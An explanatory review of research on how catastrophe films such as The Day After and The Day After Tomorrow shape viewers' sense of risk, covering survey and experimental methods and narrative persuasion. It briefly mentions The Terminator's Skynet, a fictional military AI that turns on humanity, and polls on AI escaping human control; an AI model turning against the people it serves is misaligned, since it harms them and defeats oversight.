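# Films and fiction about catastrophe: what they do to an audience's sense of risk

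## What a film about catastrophe might change, and how the change is measured

Films and fiction about catastrophe depict disasters that could end a society, such as nuclear war, abrupt climate change, a comet strike or a war against machines. Since at least 1970, psychologists and communication researchers have tried to find out whether such stories make viewers think the real danger is more likely, worry about it more, or do anything about it. Campaigners have often hoped so, while some scientists have feared that a spectacular film would make a serious warning look like entertainment.

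Much of the evidence comes from three films. *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast in November 1983, follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic ocean current and brings on a new ice age within weeks. In Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers try and fail to make politicians and television hosts care about a comet heading for Earth. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. A fourth film, James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is useful mostly as a comparison. In it, a killing machine arrives from a future in which Skynet, a military AI, has turned on humanity. People who discuss the dangers of AI have cited the film or distanced themselves from it ever since.

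### A danger nobody remembers

People judge many risks partly by what they have experienced. Hardly anyone alive has experienced a nuclear attack, and nobody has experienced a sudden ice age or an AI catastrophe, so their mental picture of these events must come from elsewhere. For AI, it came largely from stories. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

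People's mental pictures of catastrophe tend to lack concrete detail. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people, mostly Americans, thought about nuclear war. In one telephone survey, people asked to describe nuclear war typically gave about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and said more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about the human misery.

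*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines psychological distance as distance from the self, here and now. An event can be distant in time, in space, socially (it happens to people unlike oneself) or in hypotheticality, meaning that it may never happen. An ice age that might strike some foreign country in the next century is distant in all four ways. A film can reduce the first three distances by setting the ice age this winter, in a city the viewer knows, and having it happen to a likeable family. It is much less clear whether the film also makes the event seem more likely, because the viewer knows the story is made up.

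The theory also holds that people think more abstractly about distant things, but this claim has held up poorly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, randomly assigning them to a near or a far version of the same task. A separate check confirmed that people strongly felt the difference in distance, but how abstractly they thought barely changed. The effect of distance in time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment, and the effect of distance in space was 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally. Psychological distance is still a useful description of how far off a danger feels, but the evidence for the theory's account of how distance affects thinking is weak.

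It is also easy to overestimate how distant a danger feels to people, and a film can hardly make it feel closer if viewers already think it is near. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and noted that in opinion polls most people already see climate change as happening now and close by.

Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's concerns. A risk can feel close without being salient. The antinuclear activists in Fiske's review thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, far more than most people did. According to Fiske, salience strengthens whatever response a person was already inclined to make. The survivalists of the 1980s may well have had nuclear war on their minds as constantly as the activists did, but they built shelters and stored food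 because they thought it was survivable but not preventable. The activists thought the reverse and tried to prevent it. A film that makes a danger salient to its whole audience can therefore move people to respond in different ways.

### Six things that "impact" can mean

Claims that a film "raised awareness" or "had no impact" usually run several outcomes together. At least six need separate questions.

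| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Judged likelihood | How probable is this, and how probable within your lifetime? |
| Judged severity | If it happened, how bad would it be? Would you survive? |
| Worry | How concerned are you, and how often do you think about it? |
| Rank among concerns | Which problems matter most to you? |
| Support for policy | Do you favour a treaty, a tax, a safety standard? |
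| Action | Have you written to anyone, given money, joined a group, changed a habit? |

Perceived risk, worry, support for a policy and political action do not necessarily change together, as American opinion on nuclear war in the early 1980s shows. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Nationally, around 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske calculates that people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, odds that would devastate them if they came from a doctor. Yet they seldom worried about it. About 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most did nothing to support it, such as writing letters, donating money or signing petitions. Fiske does not think this was irrational, because most people lacked efficacy, the belief that they could help to prevent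 a war, and nobody could show that they were wrong.

A film can push two of these outcomes in opposite directions. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found that *The Day After Tomorrow* left British viewers slightly more concerned about climate change than before they saw it, but slightly less inclined to expect it in their own lifetimes. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes would have judged the film a success or a failure depending on which one they chose.

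Polls about AI from the autumn of 2026 show the same unevenness. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Nor did high concern put AI at the top of voters' priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list when Gallup asked voters a month later what mattered in the midterm elections.

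The last row of the table needs particular care, because researchers often measure what people say they will do and report it as action. Lowe and colleagues suspected that people made some of the pledges collected in a cinema foyer to please the person collecting them. They held discussion groups a month later, partly to test the pledges, and eleven people came.

### Viewers against non-viewers

The cheapest way to look for an effect is to survey a sample of people some time after a film's release and compare the answers of those who saw it with the answers of those who did not. Self-selection can distort this comparison, because people who choose to see a film already differ from those who don't. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults see a film about some danger, and that the film has no effect on the other 900.

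| Invented example | Number | Worried before | Worried after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers | 100 | 65 (65%) | 70 (70%) |
| Non-viewers | 900 | 450 (50%) | 450 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 515 (51.5%) | 520 (52%) |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults see a film about a catastrophe. Before the film, 65% of those viewers were already worried about such an event, compared with 50% of the other adults. Afterwards, 70% of viewers are worried. The film worried five more people, which is 5 points among viewers and half a point across the population. A researcher who surveys people only afterwards would find a 20-point gap between viewers and non-viewers and might credit all of it to the film, although 15 points of it existed beforehand. The effect on the population depends as much on how many people see the film as on how strongly it affects them. If half the adults had seen it, the same 5-point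 effect among viewers would have raised worry across the population by 2.5 points.

Real audiences do lean this way, though not always as strongly. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned German filmgoers on their way into *The Day After Tomorrow*, and 91% said climate change was very or rather probable. A representative survey of Germans published that year found that 85% were totally or rather convinced that the predicted change would come. The questions were worded differently, so the six-point gap is only a rough guide to the self-selection.

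Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also understate a film's effect. Some releases are discussed so widely that they affect people who never watch them. After *The Day After* aired, both viewers and non-viewers told researchers that they were thinking more about nuclear war. In such cases, the difference between the two groups is smaller than the combined effect of the broadcast and the discussion around it, and it can be zero even when both groups have changed.

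### Before and after a release

Surveying the public before a film comes out and again afterwards takes care of the media event, since the second survey picks up everyone the publicity has reached. The National Science Foundation (2004), the American research funder, paid for a study of this kind on *The Day After Tomorrow*, with three national surveys before, during and after the release. The plan named likelihood and severity as separate things to measure. (It also described the influence of motion pictures on risk perception as a question without any empirical research, which is odd given the dozens of studies of *The Day After*, unless a television film does not count.)

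Other events between the surveys also affect the result, so the effect of a heatwave or an election can be mistaken for that of a film. Small shifts are also hard to distinguish from sampling error. With two separate polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the difference is about four points. Detecting the half-point shift in the invented example with the usual degree of confidence would take roughly 150,000 respondents per poll. A finding of "no change in public opinion" after a film that one adult in ten saw is therefore almost no evidence of how the film affected its viewers. Interviewing the same people twice helps a good deal, because each person's earlier answer serves as the baseline.

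### At the cinema door

Some researchers have measured a film's effect by questioning people as they enter and leave the cinema. On five occasions in June 2004, Lowe and colleagues stood in the foyer of a Norwich multiplex, offered ticket-holders a discount voucher, and had them fill in nearly the same questionnaire before and after the film. Of the 404 people who began, 301 finished with usable answers. In a German study, Reusswig and colleagues matched 1,118 pairs of questionnaires from six cities. About four weeks later they reached 149 people by telephone and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers.

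Comparing each viewer with his or her earlier self removes the 15 points that spoiled the invented comparison. The method measures the mood of a self-selected audience minutes after the credits. It has no group that answered the questions twice without seeing the film, so it cannot separate the film's effect from the effect of filling in a form about climate change and then sitting for two hours with the subject in mind. Reusswig and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they had neither the time nor the money for a control group, and they advise caution with the word "impact".

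The way researchers introduce a survey to filmgoers can also affect the answers. In Norwich, 5% of respondents said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while in Germany 36% gave an interest in the climate issue as a reason. The German team had introduced its questionnaire as a climate survey from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The Norwich team gave the name of its university but chose not to mention its climate research centre. The countries and the answer options also differed, but the introductions probably explain some of the gap.

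### Random assignment

Only an experiment deals with self-selection directly. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated, then compare the two groups. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in their politics, worries and taste for disaster films, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce was caused by the film. Researchers can also vary one factor at a time, such as how much a story absorbs its audience, which psychologists call narrative transportation.

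Research on psychological distance shows how much this can change a conclusion. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 correlational studies with 36,305 participants and found, as the theory predicts, that people who felt climate change was more distant did less about it (a correlation of -0.24). It also pooled 34 experiments, with 57,855 participants, in which researchers tried to make climate change feel closer. These attempts had almost no effect on action (0.03). People who care about the climate may both feel that climate change is near and act on it, without one causing the other, or the experiments may have been too weak to change anyone's sense of distance. Attempts that worked on several dimensions of distance at once did better than those that worked on one, so a feature film might still have an effect,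 since it can work on all four for two hours.

Experiments give clear results, but their setting is artificial. Participants do not choose what they watch, often watch it alone, sometimes see only a clip, and answer questions straight afterwards. Experiments also leave out the weeks of argument that surround a big release, which may contribute to a film's effect. One experiment in Fiske's review suggested that *The Day After* upset people more because they had heard beforehand that it would.

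## How a story changes what people think likely

An experiment can show that a film changed its viewers without showing how. Psychologists who study stories have proposed that people first become absorbed in the story, picturing the events vividly, feeling something about them and becoming too caught up to argue with what they see. Weeks later, according to this explanation, they remember the content but forget that it came from a story, and treat it like other things they know. There is some evidence for each part, but much of it is not about how likely people think events are.

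### Absorption

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) is the standard work on narrative transportation. It measures transportation with a 15-item questionnaire on which readers rate, for example, how easily they could picture themselves in the scene and how much their minds wandered.

In three of the four experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, participants read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then estimated how often people die in stabbings, both across the United States and at malls in Ohio. In each experiment, the half who were more absorbed in the story gave higher estimates than the other half. Calculated from the published means, the differences were 0.43, 0.29 and 0.31 standard deviations. Labelling the story as fact or fiction mostly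 had no effect.

Green and Brock did not assign these readers to be absorbed, so people who already thought the world violent might have found the story more gripping. To check this, they asked 50 students for their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and those beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. But a modest link would be easy to miss with only 50 students. The three experiments also had no group that read something else, so they cannot show how far the story raised anyone's estimate.

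Controlling absorption was difficult. Green and Brock told some readers to hunt for words too hard for a nine-year-old, to keep them from becoming absorbed in the story. Several reported that they had tried but got caught up in the murder and forgot the task. The fourth experiment, with 258 students, therefore used a milder story about a boy and his dog starving on an ice floe. This time the word hunt lowered the average absorption score from 63.8 to 59.0, on a scale from 15 to 105. It also lowered agreement with the story's implied beliefs from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. The word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and after one of two corrections for this, the difference in beliefs was not statistically significant.

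That is reasonable evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but those beliefs were about loyalty and friendship, such as whether a person should die for a best friend. For judgements of how likely a violent death is, these experiments provide only correlational evidence.

### Events that are easy to picture

Better evidence on likelihood comes from experiments that asked people to imagine an event without giving them a story. Psychologists explain the results by the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event more likely the more easily it comes to mind. The shortcut often works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when an event comes to mind easily for another reason, such as when they have just imagined it.

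John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that imagining can also have the opposite effect. They told students about an invented disease and asked them to imagine catching it. Students whose version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those whose version had obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, came to think they were less likely to. The second group seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they would not get it.

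*I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020) reports a pilot survey of tourists in Bergen, Norway. People who could more easily imagine the consequences of climate-related events such as floods also tended to think those events more probable (a correlation of 0.44). The influence could run in either direction, because people may find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

### Two climate experiments that seem to disagree

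Two experiments have directly tested whether picturing climate disasters makes the risk seem greater. For *A causal link between mental imagery and affect-laden perception of climate change*, Karlsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2023) recruited 1,055 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 1,000. After a pilot, Bø and Wolff ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It tested "episodic future thinking", in which a person imagines living through one specific future event.

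| | American experiment (2023) | Norwegian experiment (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,000 adults, online | 170 psychology students |
| Vivid imagining | Picturing water pollution, melting ice caps, wildfires and floods in detail | Picturing oneself in particular scenes, such as driving on a flooded road |
| Comparison | Reading about the same events with no instructions, or solving visual puzzles that interfere with imagery | Thinking in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures may become more frequent |
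| When people rated the risk | Before and after | After only |
| Result | Ratings out of 100 rose by 4.8 points with vivid imagining, 2.7 with reading alone and 1.4 with the puzzles | Personal risk from climate change averaged 6.46 out of 7 with vivid imagining and 6.56 without, a difference well within chance |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The American group that imagined vividly happened to start about two points below the other two groups. By the end the three groups did not reliably differ, and the effect of imagining was detectable only because each person had answered both before and after. If Karlsson and colleagues had asked only afterwards, as Bø and Wolff did, they too would have reported no effect.

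The American effect was also small. Vivid imagining raised ratings by 2.1 points more than reading alone, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect a difference that small with a single rating afterwards. Bø and Wolff, who had planned for an effect of half a standard deviation, had 85. Their result counts against a large effect among students like theirs, but they could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

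The Norwegian students' ratings of climate change could hardly rise, since they were already around 6.5 out of 7. The two groups' thoughts also differed little in vividness. Students told to think in general terms rated their thoughts at 5.2 out of 7, against 5.5 for those told to imagine specific scenes. Karlsson and colleagues created a sharper contrast with their puzzles, which required people to rotate shapes mentally and left them less capacity to picture a flood.

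Because of how their questions were worded, neither experiment tested the central claim of the availability heuristic, that imagining an event makes it seem more probable. Bø and Wolff asked how risky it would be *if* the student experienced more floods. That question assumes the floods happen, so the answers are mostly about severity. The American scale ran from no risk to extreme risk, and people could combine likelihood and severity as they liked. Bø and Wolff point to an earlier climate study that did measure perceived probability and found that imagining specific episodes raised it.

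### Feelings

Imagining had a much larger effect on how people felt. In the American experiment, participants rated their mood from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Mood fell by 27 points among those who imagined the disasters vividly, 19 among those who only read about them and 9 among those who did the puzzles. Psychologists have long argued that people use feelings as information, so things that feel bad seem more dangerous. Karlsson and colleagues showed that imagery worsens mood and raises perceived risk, but they did not vary mood separately, so it remains an inference that the worse mood raised perceived risk. The groups did not differ in how willing they were to do things like dry their clothes on a line.

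A story about danger can make people feel good. In *Characters matter*, Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019) had 90 people in three flood-prone Montana towns use dials to record their feelings second by second as they listened to messages about flood risk. Plain scientific statements produced negative feelings. The same science told as a story about victims produced slightly negative feelings, but when the story had a hero, or a victim who became one, the feelings were positive. If people judge danger by their feelings, a flood story with a hero could leave them less alarmed than the plain scientific statements would.

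### Less arguing back

People absorbed in a story have less reason to disagree with it than with an advertisement or a speech, and objecting would spoil the fun. When Green and Brock asked students to write down their thoughts about a story of a murder at a mall, they got reactions such as "Horrifying" and hardly anything for or against a claim. So they asked 69 readers to go back through the text and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled between 10 and 11.

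Absorption may have stopped the readers from criticising the story, but noticing false notes also makes it hard to become absorbed. The experiment was too small to test whether the missing objections explained the readers' beliefs. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for perceived realism, a viewer's judgement of how far a story could happen in the real world. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 students read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity. The more absorbed readers also found the story more realistic, but either could have led to the other. This part of the sequence has the weakest experimental support.

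### Remembering the claim and forgetting the story

Most persuasion fades, but Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, predicted that the influence of fiction would grow. A reader who has just finished a novel knows where a doubtful claim came from and can discount it. Two weeks later, the reader may remember the claim but not its source. Psychologists call this kind of delayed persuasion a sleeper effect.

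At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a story about a student's kidnapping in which characters made 16 factual remarks in passing, half of them false (such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs). Another 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims straight away, and the rest two weeks later. Compared with readers of the unrelated story, false remarks lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks.

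This striking result comes from a small experiment and is less secure than it looks. The test behind it compared true remarks with false ones, and the gap between them widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points partly because agreement with the true remarks also rose. For the false remarks alone, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the growth. There is much stronger evidence that the false claims still had an effect after two weeks.

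Appel and Richter did not test whether their readers had forgotten the source, but they suggest testing this by reminding people of it before they answer. They cite two earlier experiments as support. In one, readers could say which facts came from a story just after reading it, but were less accurate after a week. In the other, descriptions of individual carjackings distorted people's ideas of what usually happens in a carjacking more after a week than at first.

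### How large the effect is on average

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, show that a single story usually has a small effect. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between encountering a story and holding the beliefs it supports. That is about a third of a standard deviation, which means the average person who had encountered the story would hold the belief more strongly than about 63% of those who had not.

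The advantage is smaller when stories are compared with a factual message on the same subject, such as a leaflet. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies and found that stories did better by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 at follow-up, which came about two months later on average. Those figures mix attitudes, intentions and other outcomes. For beliefs alone, the advantage was 0.02 at first and 0.11 later, neither distinguishable from zero. Absorption in the story explained a little of the immediate advantage and no detectable part of the later one.

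Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories lasted but did not grow. This does not necessarily contradict the Cologne result, because they measured the gap between two kinds of message, which would stay the same if both effects grew or faded by the same amount. All but two of their studies were also about health, and a story about cancer screening may affect people differently from one about the end of civilisation.

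It is unclear whether film persuades better than print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a small effect for stories in audio and video and no significant effect for stories in print. Oschatz and Marker found no reliable difference between the two. A film's main advantage over a leaflet may be that people choose to watch it to the end.

### What this predicts for films

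If the sequence is roughly right, a film should make a catastrophe seem more likely, especially when viewers already half believe it could happen but have never pictured it. Nuclear war in the early 1980s probably fit this description, since Fiske found that most people thought of it in abstract terms. The effect should be strongest when the film is absorbing, is set somewhere familiar, and lets viewers follow each step from their own lives to the disaster.

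The same film should do little to change how likely the danger seems to people who already worry about it and can picture it, as the Norwegian students could. These people are also the most likely to go to see a film about it.

A film about a catastrophe could make it seem less likely if viewers cannot see how it would come about. A film can show them a frozen city, whereas Sherman's students had to imagine the disease unaided. But viewers still have to imagine how an ice age could arrive within weeks, and if they can't, they may take that as a reason to think it won't happen. A film may also make the wrong danger seem likelier. A film about killer robots makes killer robots easier to picture, which need not make an AI catastrophe without robots seem any likelier. Heroes are also a problem if they leave the audience feeling safe.

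Viewers' concern about a catastrophe could also change without a matching change in how likely they think it is, because imagery affects feelings much more than ratings of risk. This happened with the Norwich audience of *The Day After Tomorrow*. If Appel and Richter are right about memory, a questionnaire in the foyer is also too early to measure what viewers will believe a few weeks later, when they remember the claim that an ocean current can shut down within days but not where they heard it.

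## The Day After (1983) and American views of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, many Americans thought a nuclear war was possible but could describe one only in general terms. *The Day After* is therefore a fair test of whether a film can make a catastrophe seem more likely by helping people picture it. Dozens of researchers studied the broadcast and generally found that people thought more about nuclear war afterwards and expected its effects to be worse, but that few changed their minds about arms policy. The findings conflict on whether people came to see a war as more likely.

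### The film

Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, traces the film to Brandon Stoddard, president of ABC Motion Pictures, who had the idea after seeing a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people, without scenes in the president's bunker or war rooms. The main characters are a doctor from suburban Kansas City, a farming family busy with a daughter's wedding, and an airman from a missile base. They know a crisis is growing in Germany and hope it will pass, as the Cuban missile crisis did. After the attack, the doctor treats casualties in the only working hospital in the area, the government asks farmers to scrape contaminated soil off their fields, and squatters kill the bride's father. The film ends with the doctor dying in the ruins of his home.

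No character in The Day After argues for or against nuclear weapons. The film-makers cut a reference to the new American missiles that were about to go into Western Europe. They also made the film without the Defense Department's help, because the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. They were less neutral in other ways. Edward Hume, the writer, worked from antinuclear books and from reports that stressed how much a war would destroy. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been suggesting that Americans could survive a nuclear war quite easily, and one said they could if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

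ABC closed the film with text on a black screen warning that a real attack would probably be worse. The text also expressed the hope that the images would move nations and their leaders to find "means to avert the fateful day" (quoted in Powell's 2023 master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). It did not name any means, but John Corry, the television critic of *The New York Times*, took the word "means" as code for disarmament.

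### Weeks of argument

The film aired on Sunday 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people, more than had ever watched a television film. It had a 46 rating and a 62 share, meaning that 46% of homes with a television watched it, as did 62% of homes with a set on at the time. More than half of American homes did not watch, so researchers could easily find non-viewers to compare with viewers, but people who had not heard about the film were much harder to find.

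Campaigners had been preparing for the broadcast since the summer. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the two superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained copies in advance and sent local groups kits for viewing parties. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. The preacher Jerry Falwell called the film a pre-emptive strike against nuclear deterrence and demanded airtime to reply. The White House communications director complained that the film would leave people feeling hopeless.

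Others worried that the film would distress viewers. According to The Outline's *World Dispatch*, trailers advised people not to watch alone, and ABC gave out an eight-page guide to nuclear war and fallout. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued the first parental warning in its history. All this was also effective advertising. Audience forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million, and Overpeck attributes much of the difference to the controversy.

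When the film ended, ABC went straight to a live discussion. The host, Ted Koppel, first assured viewers that Lawrence, Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were all still there. He then interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, so viewers who kept watching heard the administration's interpretation within minutes. Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and added that American policy had rested on this view for decades. A panel followed, with three former senior officials (Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Brent Scowcroft), the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel.

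A media event large enough to affect even people who don't watch it requires an audience with few other things to watch. A historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* calls the film "water cooler television", which has become rare since the old networks lost their dominance.

### Views on arms policy

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of people across the country by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They found that it did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not set off a new campaign against nuclear weapons. To their surprise, President Reagan gained support, which they describe as a "rally-round-the-flag"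 effect, the rise in popularity that presidents often get during an international crisis.

Other polls gave similar results. Overpeck cites one from George Washington University, probably the same survey, in which support for the freeze stayed level. Another, reported in *Time*, showed more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the film. Fiske lists 14 reports, two of them news stories, that found no effect on policy preferences. They ranged from national polls to surveys of a single classroom, conducted from minutes to months after the film. Since researchers asked different people different questions and got similar answers, one badly designed survey is unlikely to explain the result.

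Support for a freeze had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 showed that as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one, and that about as many doubted the Soviet Union would keep to it. Fiske also points out that the film did not deal with policy, which seems to me the more important explanation. People disagreed about how to prevent a nuclear war, while the film showed how terrible one would be, which hardly anybody disputed. Reagan could call the film well handled and say that it was exactly why he was pursuing his policies.

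A television news programme interviewed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear weapons debate. The Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, thought the film was a slap in the face for complacent people and expected the public to become active. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought it was propaganda meant to prepare Americans for disarmament. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film that supported or undermined their position.

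An earlier study suggests that the fictional story was not the reason *The Day After* failed to change viewers' policy preferences. In 1970, researchers tested a documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which used footage of the real destruction. According to Fiske, it made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences either.

### Thoughts, feelings and intentions

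Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disputed the impression that the film had no effect. They argued that the polls had concentrated on government policy and missed other effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that nuclear war had become more salient and that people's feelings about it, estimates of its probability and intentions to act had all changed.

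Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film, and the mood was depressive. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less sure that they wanted to. Their emotional response to the idea had become more passive, and they had less faith that they could help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

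Fiske describes two other surveys, one by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, in which people became more pessimistic about things the film shows in detail: shelters, food, medical care, public order and the chances of rebuilding the country. Feldman and Sigelman also found that worry about nuclear war and time spent thinking about it increased most among less-educated viewers. People who had read about the issue in newspapers or discussed it with others also thought about it more. The extra attention faded within several weeks.

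The evidence on likelihood is less consistent. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people's estimates of the chance of war had changed, and the poll in *Time* suggested that viewers thought war less likely after the film. Fiske reviewed all the studies available in 1986 and concluded that the film had essentially no effect on perceived likelihood. She concluded the same about efficacy, which contradicts Schofield and Pavelchak's report that it declined.

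The studies do not support the prediction that a vivid film makes its subject seem more probable. This may be because *The Day After* made the aftermath of an attack much easier to picture than the decisions that would lead to one. A viewer might even have concluded that no leader would start anything so horrible, though no study seems to have tested this.

It is also hard to say how many people acted on their intentions. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, most of them in favour of the film. Overpeck says the White House switchboard operators needed a day to count their calls, whereas Fiske, citing earlier work by Schofield and Pavelchak, says the switchboard was not flooded. People did ring a toll-free antinuclear number and contact groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske notes that they mostly wanted information.

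### Two small studies

Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. Steyaert's team gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film, and to another 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare.

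The team suggested that the publicity had made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but without the film's grim images in mind. This is possible, but most comparable studies had found no such effect, and students who skip such a film may differ from those who watch it in ways that also affect how their opinions develop. Schofield and Pavelchak's results go against the prediction itself, since their respondents felt less able to help but were more likely to say they would try.

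*War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) examined whether the film had harmed viewers' mental state. Professional bodies had warned of psychiatric effects, and the federal emergency agency had taken on extra staff. The team tested 37 people immediately before and after they watched, 19 in a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, and it rose in 28 of the 32 people with complete scores. Depression and hostility also increased.

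Three days later, the 19 people who returned a final questionnaire were back to about where they had started. The other 18 had dropped out, and they may have included the people the film upset most. About a third of the original group were active in antinuclear groups, so the sample was hardly typical of viewers. However, the activists' mood worsened no more than anyone else's.

Daniel and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of other unpleasant films. A film of accidents in a woodworking shop had raised men's anxiety by 14 points, against 11 for *The Day After*. A documentary about a slaughterhouse had raised men's depression scores by 4.5 points, against 7 for *The Day After*. The groups were small and the comparison is rough, but it fits Schofield and Pavelchak's description of the response as depressive.

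The expected panic did not occur, and the telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Daniel and colleagues think the publicity had prepared people for what they would see. But an experiment in Fiske's review suggested that warnings made the film more upsetting. Both could be true if the warnings made people feel worse but also kept them from being surprised.

### What each comparison could detect

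The studies measured different things and started at different times. Publicity for the film had been building for weeks, so the date of the first questionnaire largely determined how much of its effect a study could detect.

| Study | First measurement | Second measurement | What could cause a difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossen and colleagues | Broadcast evening, before the film | Same evening, after the film | The film and whatever followed it that night |
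| Schofield and Pavelchak | Two weeks before the broadcast | After the broadcast | The film, the last two weeks of publicity, the arguments afterwards and other news |
| Daniel and colleagues | Immediately before the film | Immediately after, then three days later | The film, and the setting in which people watched it |

The survey on the night of the broadcast had a great advantage, because very little else could happen in the few hours between the two sets of calls. But the people who answered the first calls had already been through the controversy, so any changes in their views caused by the publicity in October were already part of the starting point. People interviewed just after the film also hadn't had time to talk about it at work or read about it in the newspaper.

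Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so they could record some of the effect of the publicity. A comparison of viewers with non-viewers could have missed most of it. Suppose the share of people who often think about nuclear war rises from 20% to 35% among viewers and from 20% to 32% among everyone else. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards would find a three-point gap and conclude that the film had failed to change how often people thought about nuclear war, even though the share had risen by at least 12 points in both groups.

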